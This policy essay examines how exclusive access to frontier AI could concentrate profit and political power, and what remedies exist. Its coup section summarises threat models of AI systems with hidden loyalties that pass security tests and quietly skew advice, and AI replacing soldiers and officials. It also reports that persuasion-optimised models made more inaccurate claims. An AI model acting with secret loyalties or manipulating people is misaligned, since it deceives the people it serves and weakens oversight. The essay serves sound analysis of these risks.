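Even a large gap in capability can produce a small gap in profit, because firms still have to test, manufacture and get approval for what an oracle suggests. Suppose one drug company's oracle proposes 600 promising molecules a year and a rival's proposes 100, but each company can test only 50. The better oracle also ranks its suggestions more accurately, so 12% of its picks pass the tests, compared with 8% of the rival's. The first company ends up with six successful molecules and the rival with four. It started with six times as many candidates but has only 50% more successful ones, and both companies still face years of clinical trials before they can sell anything.

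Project Glasswing's partners hit the same kind of limit within weeks, because the model found flaws faster than their engineers could repair them. An even better model would have found more flaws, but the partners would have had no more engineers to repair them.

Customers may also be slow to switch, which can protect a leader after its technical advantage has gone. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which ran on the same OpenAI models, accounted for another 30%. A year later, OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, although Korinek and Vipra considered the best models close substitutes. But this lead was not very profitable. Many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

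Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future among many, in which AI companies keep competing. By 2045 the world economy has grown to $672tn a year, and each of four AI companies has $10tn in annual revenue. But competition has cut their profit margins to 1%, about the same as a supermarket's, so each makes $100bn in profit, a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profits today. The developers hold little market power, and most of the gain goes to whoever uses the answers.

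A small gap in capability can produce a large gap in profit. If two companies find the same molecule a week apart, only the first to file can patent it. The profits from a short lead can also outlast the lead. A firm that earns $2bn from being six months ahead can spend it on factories, which it will still own when its rivals' models catch up.

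## How could a firm turn better answers into political power?

A firm has political power if it can change what a government does or stop a government from acting against it. A firm can also spend its profits on gaining this power. An oracle can suggest how to get it, but someone still has to lobby legislators, win over voters or use secret information.

People can gain political power gradually or seize it all at once. A firm that gets one helpful clause into each year's tax bill gains power gradually, and voters, courts or the next legislature can still take it away. In a seizure, a small group takes control of the state and removes those checks. The most frightening arguments are about seizure, but almost all the evidence is about gradual influence.

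### Money

The economist Luigi Zingales argued in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) that a firm can use its money to gain political influence, then use that influence to make more money. He called this a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. In Akimitsu's summary of Zingales, market power gives a firm both the motive and the means to do this.

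Suppose a rule against foreign competitors would raise a firm's profits by 20%, and a $20m lobbying campaign would make the rule 15 percentage points more likely to pass. A firm that earns $1bn a year would gain $200m from the rule, so the campaign is worth 15% of that, or $30m, in the first year alone. A firm that earns $100m could expect only $3m, so it wouldn't pay for the campaign even if it had the cash.

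Zingales says that how far the circle goes depends on conditions outside the market, including campaign finance law, the media and the independence of courts and prosecutors. Changing the formal rules may not be enough. Akimitsu cites Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2008), who showed how elites can respond by investing more in informal power. For example, if a new law caps donations, a firm can hire more lobbyists.

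Researchers disagree about how much political influence money buys. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to work against the donor. But Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) studied 93 companies that had lobbied for a one-off American tax break on foreign profits, and found that they saved about $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying for it. Because that campaign succeeded, the figure is a poor guide to the average return on lobbying, but it suggests that money works best on technical provisions that few voters follow.

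An oracle could help with this kind of lobbying. Lobbyists give busy legislators information, such as a finished amendment or an estimate of the jobs at stake in a district. A firm with a better model could search a thousand-page bill for the three definitions that matter most to its business and draft a plausible replacement for each by the next morning. But opponents can use AI too, and spotting a suspicious clause is probably easier than inventing one, so a newspaper or a rival with a $20 subscription might catch it. The firm would have the greatest advantage on bills that nobody else is checking.

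### Persuading voters

A firm could also try to change what voters want. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers then measured participants' agreement with the model's position on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with that of a control group.

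The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Training models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. The best prompt told the model to offer plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point on average, and using ten times as much computing to train a model added about 1.6 points. Training a small open-weight model specifically to persuade made it about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. Exclusive access to a frontier model may therefore give a firm a smaller lead in persuasion than in mathematics or security.

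The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When everything was set for maximum persuasion, opinion moved by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the models' claims in that setup were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. This doesn't prove that the false claims changed people's minds, because the same models made about four times as many claims overall. But an oracle that answers only truthfully might be somewhat less persuasive.

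Opinions about candidates may be harder to move than opinions about issues. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points. AI can now persuade people better than expert humans can in written conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

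All these experiments had a ready audience, because researchers can pay people to argue with a chatbot for several minutes. A campaign has to find people who are willing. Suppose an election has 10 million voters, 2% of them have such a conversation, and 5% of those switch from one candidate to the other. The 10,000 switched votes change the margin by 20,000, or 0.2 percentage points. If 60% of the effect fades before election day, the margin changes by only 0.08 points. That is rarely enough to change the result, although Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by fewer than 11,000 votes.

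A developer with a popular chatbot already has the audience, so it could reach far more than 2% of voters by slanting the chatbot's answers to political questions. The chatbot would no longer be the honest oracle of Bostrom's warning, but the developer could slant its answers without making it lie, by controlling which true facts it mentioned. Journalists and rivals could check for a slant by asking several chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers, but they would find it much harder to detect one that appeared only in answers given to a few hundred officials.

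### Governments that depend on a supplier

AI developers may not need to persuade a government that depends on them. The economist Albert Hirschman made this argument about countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In 1938 Germany supplied about half of Bulgaria's imports and bought more than half of its exports, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of German trade. Stopping trade would have done little harm to Germany and serious harm to Bulgaria, so Germany could make demands without having to carry out a threat.

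Hirschman thought a country's power over a weaker trading partner depended on how much the partner gained from the trade, how long and painful replacing it would be, and how strong the local interests that lived off it were. All three factors apply to a ministry that relies on a firm's question-answering AI. Suppose the AI's answers save the ministry $1bn a year. If the ministry is cut off and can change supplier in a month, it loses about $83m in savings. If it needs two years to rebuild its procedures, retrain its staff and repeat its security checks, it loses $2bn. The ministry may also employ people whose careers depend on the existing system and who will argue for keeping it.

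A supplier could learn from a ministry's questions, as it could from a company's. Akimitsu cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), who distinguish two ways a state can exploit its control of a network. It can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Their argument is about states, but a supplier could be in a similar position. For example, news that a trade ministry had asked about a 25% tariff on batteries would be worth money to battery traders. Running the model on the ministry's own computers would remove most of this risk.

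Competition limits developers' power over governments, as it does over other customers. A government that disagrees with one developer can usually turn to another. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI agreed to supply the military instead. The Federal Reserve had less choice when it wanted Mythos, because for a time no other model was as good at finding software flaws.

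Developers depend on governments too. They need permits for data centres, connections to the electricity grid, and chips whose supply chain runs through several countries. Akimitsu calculates that the cost of a scarce mineral barely affects the price of the finished product, so the main danger to a buyer is losing the supply. One country refines or produces most of the world's gallium, graphite and rare earths. That country could therefore hurt a developer more by withholding an export licence than the developer could hurt it by withdrawing its chatbot.

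### The encryption discoveries of 2026

Late in 2026, private companies used AI to discover a secret that governments badly needed to know. Earlier that year, Anthropic had been open about this kind of research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

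The next discoveries did affect encryption in use. OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there for anyone to find. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

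The public first heard about this on 2 December, in a joint statement from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and two other federal bodies. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on the same day the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the new American standards for these methods.

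According to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, supported the government's call. Nobody told the public which encryption methods were affected.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the government and the developers had been in private talks since the summer. At least three developers, including Google to a lesser extent, had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause, though VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them did.

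According to Digg's December summary, The New York Times also reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause and to leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA then disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' statement doesn't mention a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

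A company can do little on its own with a weakness in encryption. To read someone's messages, an attacker has to intercept them and may then need a great deal of computing power. An intelligence agency has the intercepted messages, the specialists and often the legal authority. A software company that read its competitor's messages would be committing a crime. The weaknesses were therefore probably more useful to a state than to the firms that found them. In principle, a firm could offer a government its knowledge or its silence and ask it to award a contract or drop an investigation in return. No public evidence suggests that either company did this, and both say they reported the weaknesses promptly.

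The discoveries did give the two private companies some influence. They consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when, so they helped decide what other people would learn about how safe their own communications were. The companies also learned early how urgent the problem was, and both now plan to replace their own vulnerable systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. A bank that doesn't know which methods are weak can follow the same official advice, but it can't tell as easily which of its systems to fix first.

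The security researcher Christopher Soghoian was more critical. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he wrote that, as he understood it, the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. If they speak, they risk losing access to information about the biggest event of their careers. By then, the government's civilian standards agency had published one statement, which named no algorithms. Whoever controls access to such a secret can therefore influence the people best qualified to criticise how it is handled, even without asking them for anything.

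This kind of influence may not last long, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months. Suppose four other laboratories each have an independent 10% chance per month of finding a particular weakness. The probability that none finds it within six months is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. A firm that tried to bargain with the secret would have to act quickly, and the government might get the same answer from someone else.

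### Seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed argument that AI could help someone take over a state. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to administer the country, and enough civilians to keep working. Any of these groups can make a coup fail by refusing. AI systems more capable than humans could do these people's jobs instead, so a very small group, or even one person, might be able to seize power in an established democracy.

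Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors:

- A head of state or military leader could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The head of an AI project could build in secret loyalties, for example in military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
- A few people in a company or a government could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack.

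Much of this depends on AI that can act. If a system only answers questions, the first risk factor disappears, because the system can't patrol a street or issue passports. The second remains but is weaker. A system secretly loyal to its maker could give ministers slightly worse advice whenever their interests conflicted with the maker's, but this would work only while the ministers trusted the advice and didn't compare it with anyone else's.

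Exclusive access survives best, because planning and weapons design consist largely of answering questions. A question-answering AI might work out which officers are unhappy, which law gives a president emergency powers, or how to disable a telephone network. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that military coups are mostly a matter of coordination. Officers tend to join the side they expect to win, so conspirators try to make success look inevitable, often by taking over a broadcaster early. Good advice could help them do this, but they are already in the army, while the head of a software company has no soldiers to command.

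Recruiting helpers for a plot is dangerous because any of them might report it. Suppose each person who learns of the plot has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is about 67% with 20 people but under 2% with 200. An oracle might devise a plan that needs fewer people or help choose those least likely to talk, but someone still has to approach each of them. If a plot needed 200 people, AI agents that could replace 180 of them would help it far more than better advice that still left it needing all 200.

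The difference between oracles, which answer questions, and agents, which act, protects a state only while the oracle's owner has no agents, and an oracle could help build them. The leading models of 2026 already work as both. They can't yet replace an army or a civil service, and that limit protects states more than any rule that AI should only answer questions.

Human labour also protects people against gradual change. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) mentions an argument that power is widely shared today partly because economies and states need people's work, thought and consent. If AI removes that need, strikes, consumer boycotts and perhaps even votes lose some of their force. Nobody would have to plan this, and it might not break any law. An oracle reduces the need for human thought but leaves most physical work to people, so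 they would keep some of their ability to refuse.

### What governments can still do

Governments still have courts, police and armies, and in 2026 the American government repeatedly used its legal powers over developers. Its export order in June cut off every customer's access to Anthropic's two best models the day it arrived. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026).

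Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. The company's models could presumably advise its lawyers very well, but a subpoena is binding no matter how good the advice. The investigation's outcome will be better evidence of the firm's political power than its existence, because a firm with better answers might still win the case or negotiate a mild settlement.

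The AI industry's money didn't obviously buy it what it wanted in the November 2026 elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a large campaign group that favoured light regulation. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups campaigning for AI safety did well. It also said that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expected the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

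One election is weak evidence that such spending fails. The Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and Transformer found that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so many of the industry's candidates may have lost for other reasons. Not all developers backed the losing side, either. Anthropic had given $20m to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The campaigns also tested ordinary political money rather than a superior oracle, and nobody has reported that either side had exclusive access to a model that could plan a better campaign.

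Power can also become concentrated in a strong government. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". This limits what a developer can do alone, but it also lets a few officials learn what the strongest models can do before the legislature or the courts do. Davidson and colleagues worry about officials as much as executives. If a company with the best answers joined with a government, the company would gain the backing of an army and the government would gain the answers, which would overcome the main weakness of each.

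### How experts rate the risk

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, power centralisation averaged 3.47 if organisations and governments continued as they were. That put it fourth, 0.02 points behind the three risks that tied for first. When the researchers asked all the experts to name their top three concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

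The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 25%. The category includes power held by governments as well as firms, and it also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the 18% isn't an estimate of the chance of a coup. Harm could count as catastrophic if it involved a million deaths, a loss of more than $100bn, or something like the worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who expected great economic damage from a few dominant companies could therefore give the same rating as one who feared a dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

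The experts' estimate fell from 18% to 11% with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Their estimate for competitive dynamics, the danger that developers race each other and release unsafe systems, fell further, from about 17% to 7%. One participant thought power centralisation was especially persistent because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The participant considered the resulting advantage hard to reverse "through technical interventions alone".

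## What could keep access from concentrating power?

Some firms lack money, others lack permission, and developers have models that nobody outside can use at any price. Each problem needs a different remedy. A grant of computing time wouldn't have helped a firm that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing, and an invitation to the project wouldn't pay for a run that costs $6.5m. Some of the remedies also interfere with each other.

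### Paying for the computing

Governments can narrow the gap in budgets by buying computers and lending them out. In January 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6bn over six years on a National AI Research Resource. A year later the National Science Foundation began a pilot using government machines and computing time donated by companies. The pilot mainly serves researchers and teachers, so it does little for a small battery maker.

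The European Union's AI Factories do more for businesses by giving startups and small firms free time on public supercomputers. One standard grant provides up to 50,000 chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, the full grant is worth $150,000, or about 2% of what the tokens in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would cost at public prices. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225m. At the same rental price, a full year of its time would be worth about $143m, enough to buy the tokens for 22 such runs.

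A public supercomputer can't run the best commercial models unless their developers hand over the trained parameters, which they rarely do. A government that wants small firms to use those models has to buy access for them, which adds to the developers' revenue. Officials usually ration free computing time by asking applicants to describe their projects, and a firm with a promising idea may not want to explain it to a committee. A lottery would solve that problem, but it would also fund some pointless projects.

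A government can also pay for a model of its own. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose parameters and training recipe are public. No company can withdraw it or raise its price. But Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, and staying close to them would mean paying for a new model every year. If training costs halve every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib assume, a public developer that stayed two years behind the leader would pay about an eighth of what the leader had paid. Its model would be good enough to answer most questions about employment law, but not good enough for a firm racing to patent a molecule.

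Sharp and colleagues point out that making a model's parameters free removes only one obstacle, because the user still needs computers and engineers. Renting a model over the internet avoids that need but leaves the user dependent on whoever runs it.

### Rules about who may buy

For restricted systems, the easiest reform would be to publish the criteria for access, give reasons for refusals and let someone independent hear appeals. A 2019 European regulation required part of this from online marketplaces and app stores, which had to give a business their reasons, and normally 30 days' notice, before closing its account. The regulation didn't cover suppliers of AI models, and Windsurf got less than five days' notice. Firms have even less recourse when the US government restricts access through export controls, because the statute exempts those decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial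 review.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded and federally overseen body to test models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Its voluntary reviews could eventually become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. The body could also hear appeals from firms that developers turn away, but the largest developers would presumably provide most of its funding.

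Exclusive access could also expire after a set time unless an outside body agreed to extend it. A 30-day limit would have opened Mythos Preview to everyone in early May 2026, when Glasswing's partners were still finding flaws faster than they could repair them. This is a serious drawback, so any fixed limit would need an exception for unrepaired flaws, but a developer could always cite such flaws to justify an extension.

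Developers have a financial reason to keep restrictions short. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in its first few months on general sale, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months from when the model is ready, a nine-week delay uses up about a third of it. Ball added that nobody builds a $100bn data centre to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government. The White House's request for a staged release of GPT-5.6 also divided President Trump's allies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access departed from a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

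A stronger rule would require developers to supply everyone on equal terms. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St Louis to admit their competitors. Lawyers later developed this into the idea of an essential facility. In the version an appeals court applied to the telephone company AT&T in 1983, a competitor has to show that a monopolist controls the facility, that competitors can't reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist has refused to let them use it, and that sharing it is feasible.

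A frontier model would probably fail on the second point. OpenAI came close to Mythos Preview on one security test within a month, so a court would be unlikely to find that model impossible to duplicate. American judges have also grown wary of the doctrine. Vincent and colleagues quote Justice Antonin Scalia, who warned in a 2004 case about Verizon that heavy intervention could "diminish the incentive for the monopolist, the rival, or both to invest".

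Telephone law, by contrast, regulates access without requiring anyone to prove abuse of a monopoly. Since 1934, American telephone companies have had a duty not to discriminate unreasonably between customers who want the same service. In 1996 Congress also made local companies lease parts of their networks to competitors. The two sides fought in court over the terms for much of the next eight years, and some competitors stopped seeking household customers after a court threw out key rules in 2004.

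*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* favours rules set in advance, like those for telephones, over lawsuits after the damage is done. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* counters that early enforcement could protect the firms it was supposed to restrain, because in a young market a partnership or cloud-computing deal that looks exclusionary may be how a smaller firm gets the assets it needs to compete. This is a good reason not to ban such deals, but a weaker argument against simply requiring firms to publish their terms and apply them to everyone.

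Distillation is a harder problem for that duty, because a developer that had to supply its rivals would help them copy its model. The law could let developers refuse to supply direct competitors. But a developer that enters programming, finance and drug discovery has direct competitors in all three, so it could refuse the customers who most need protection.

### What developers keep for themselves

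Outsiders can't judge a developer's advantage if they don't know what AI it has. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to regularly send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The public doesn't see these summaries, and they concern disasters rather than commercial advantage.

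Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed more. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an unreleased "Model 2" that the company included in its August report. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suggests several good reasons for holding Model 2 back, such as that it might be dangerous, be specialised for internal work, or speed up other developers. Competitors and regulators could now at least see that the gap existed, though the report described the position on 15 July, so its information was already a month old.

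Publishing the score can encourage rivals to race. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes work after hearing a rumour, and a published score gives rivals more reliable information than a rumour does. Firms could avoid this by reporting the score confidentially to a regulator, but then customers wouldn't see it.

Someone also has to check what the developers disclose. The evaluator METR examined a February report by Anthropic in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including the company's monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research. Readers therefore had to trust METR's review, which depended on the accuracy of what Anthropic sent.

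Developers moved towards closer outside inspection in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees would have access much like that of Anthropic's own staff. The company compared the arrangement to having examiners work inside a bank. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't block their reports. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

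A bank's regulator can legally compel it to hand over documents, but these assessors have no such power, and a developer can simply end the arrangement. Even with legal powers, dozens of examiners working inside JPMorgan didn't prevent a trading loss of more than $6bn in 2012. The assessors' expertise is also mostly in dangerous behaviour by models, although METR lists an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October, which is directly relevant to whether a leading company can extend its lead. To detect commercial misuse, assessors would also have to see what the staff ask the unreleased models and what the company does with the answers.

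Trading is the easiest use of an answer to hide, and current law may not stop it. In the 1970s Vincent Chiarella, a New York printer, handled takeover documents with the companies' names left blank. He worked out the names, bought shares and made about $30,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1980 because he had no duty to the people who sold him the shares. A developer whose oracle worked out the next takeover from public news would have an even stronger defense, since it wouldn't have used anybody's private documents. A 1997 ruling made it illegal to trade on information taken in breach of a duty to its source, which might cover a developer that traded on its customers' questions.

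A new rule could forbid developers and their staff to trade on answers from any model that outsiders can't buy access to. Regulators already have records of trades and could compare them with records of the questions put to the model. Profits from early knowledge also reward discovery, as Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, so the rule would weaken that incentive. It would also be hard to decide whom the rule should cover, because a hedge fund that trains its own model and trades on the answers is doing a more effective version of what hedge funds have always done.

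### Who decides what to ask

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also noted that it could matter a great deal which questions people ask an oracle, in what order, and how they report and spread the answers. One remedy for unequal access is therefore to give others some control over how an oracle's owner uses it, which doesn't require giving everyone an oracle.

In the most modest version, the developer logs every question to its strongest model, including its executives' questions, and publishes a hash of the log each day, as Anthropic did for its unrepaired software flaws. An investigator could then tell if the developer later altered the log. Such a log would have helped with Tristan Buckmaster's complaint, because an investigator could have checked what OpenAI's staff and agents had looked at, and when. But it would also reveal the company's plans in detail, which would make it a valuable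 target for theft.

Several people could share authority over the most sensitive questions. For example, a question about weaknesses in encryption might need approval from any three of five people. If each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is 0.9%, compared with 10% for one person deciding alone. If each has an independent 10% chance of being absent or stubborn, a legitimate question is still approved 99.1% of the time. These figures depend on the five being independent, so they don't hold if all five work for the same chief executive.

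The court that approves American intelligence surveillance shows how outside approval can become routine. Between 1979 and 2012, it rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. Its defenders say officials withdrew or rewrote weak applications before the judges ruled. But the judges heard only from the government, and a panel that heard only from a developer would have the same weakness.

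The oracle itself could refuse to answer. Bostrom suggested building one that wouldn't answer if it predicted that doing so would have catastrophic consequences, by some rough standard. Developers now have written policies of this kind. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme societal, military or economic control, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The reasoning is that power grabs have always needed many people's cooperation, so Claude should withhold its own. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

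Refusal addresses the weakness that most worries Davidson and colleagues, the replacement of reluctant humans with obedient machines. But Anthropic's constitution covers its mainstream, generally available models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it. An insider with bad intentions would look for one of those. A conspirator also doesn't have to mention the conspiracy. They can ask which law gives a president emergency powers and, days later, how a telephone exchange works, which are questions that law students and engineers ask too.

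Ordinary commercial dominance is even harder to prevent through refusals. A model that refused to help a company gain market share would be useless to every business, including small ones, and no single question about prices or suppliers shows when a company's success has become a threat.

### Sharing the money

If a few firms do make enormous gains, other people could still get a share. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. They suggested measuring profits against the output of the whole world economy. In one illustrative schedule, a firm pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. For a world economy of $100tn a year, the payments would be:

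| Firm's annual profit | Share of world output | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 0.1% | $0 |
| $500bn | 0.5% | $4bn |
| $2tn | 2% | $209bn |
| $20tn | 20% | $6.8tn |

A firm has little to lose by signing early, when such profits seem remote, and it may gain goodwill. But it also has little reason to keep the promise once the profits arrive. OpenAI's cap on returns was the closest thing to a test. In 2019 the company limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. It abandoned the cap in its 2025 restructuring, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26% instead.

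The clause would also miss many of the gains. In Goldstein and Salib's imagined 2045, none of the four AI companies would earn enough to pay anything, even though their customers might have become very rich.

Governments can tax those customers too, and a tax doesn't depend on a promise. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at a marginal rate of 78% and has saved much of the money in a public fund. But a developer can shift patents and profits to another country fairly easily, which an oil company can't do with its oil fields. The 15% global minimum tax that more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 was meant to limit this, but firms with money to spend on lobbying will try to weaken any such tax. Even a firm that pays in full still has its exclusive oracle. A windfall clause may even increase a firm's influence if it lets the firm choose who receives the money.

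Vincent and colleagues want journalists, scientists and other producers of information to form organisations and negotiate with AI companies over the use of their work before the profits are made. These organisations could ask for payment, reports on how companies use the data, or limits on what companies build with it. Vincent and colleagues prefer this to relying on regulation, because AI developers have political influence and regulators are slow. They also doubt that open models would be enough while the best closed models are better, or while only firms with capital can profit from the open ones.

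Joint bargaining has precedents, such as the American society that has collected royalties for songwriters since 1914. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5bn, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over pirated copies. Although this was a lawsuit rather than a negotiation, it showed that scattered authors can win large sums when they act together. Writers who fix a common price risk breaking competition law, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to create a legal safe harbour for them.

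Their bargaining power may be shrinking, because developers increasingly train models on problems that a program can generate and check. High prices for data could also hurt newcomers more than established developers that have already trained on it. Client firms might do better by bargaining over the records of their conversations with AI products, which developers can't make themselves. Vincent and colleagues include such records in their proposal. A group of battery makers, for example, could agree to buy only from developers that promise not to use their questions.

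### Releasing the models themselves

If a developer publishes its model's parameters, people can use the model without applying for access, and no one can later take that access away. Criminals can use it too, and the developer can't recall the model to stop them.

In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom separated two problems with very advanced AI. The control problem is how to make a system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. Bostrom thought openness would help with one part of the political problem, because a small group is less likely to monopolise AI if many developers have similar systems. Elon Musk gave the same reason for co-founding OpenAI in 2015.

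But openness also makes the race closer, and this worried Bostrom more. Suppose making a powerful system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first. If everyone shares the same methods, its lead may be only a few weeks, and pausing for the safety work means handing the lead to someone less careful. A developer with a small lead faces the same problem if the safe version runs a hundred times slower. In 2026 the closest competitors were less than six months apart, so no developer could count on having enough time.

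Bostrom also doubted that openness would always spread power. If everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, and governments and rich companies have most of it. And if a field shares its ideas until only one insight is missing, a small group could supply it and take control of the future.

Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and a developer's goals and governance, but was more doubtful about sharing code and scientific results. Openness early in development has fewer drawbacks than openness near the end, since early results will have spread by then anyway. But a developer that keeps the option of closing later can't credibly promise to share the benefits, which was a main reason for being open.

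Later writers have questioned whether holding models back is the safe choice. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access, and that this might be more dangerous than letting society use the same tools to defend itself. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that already posed by closed models, search engines and other tools. It found that most existing studies hadn't measured this.

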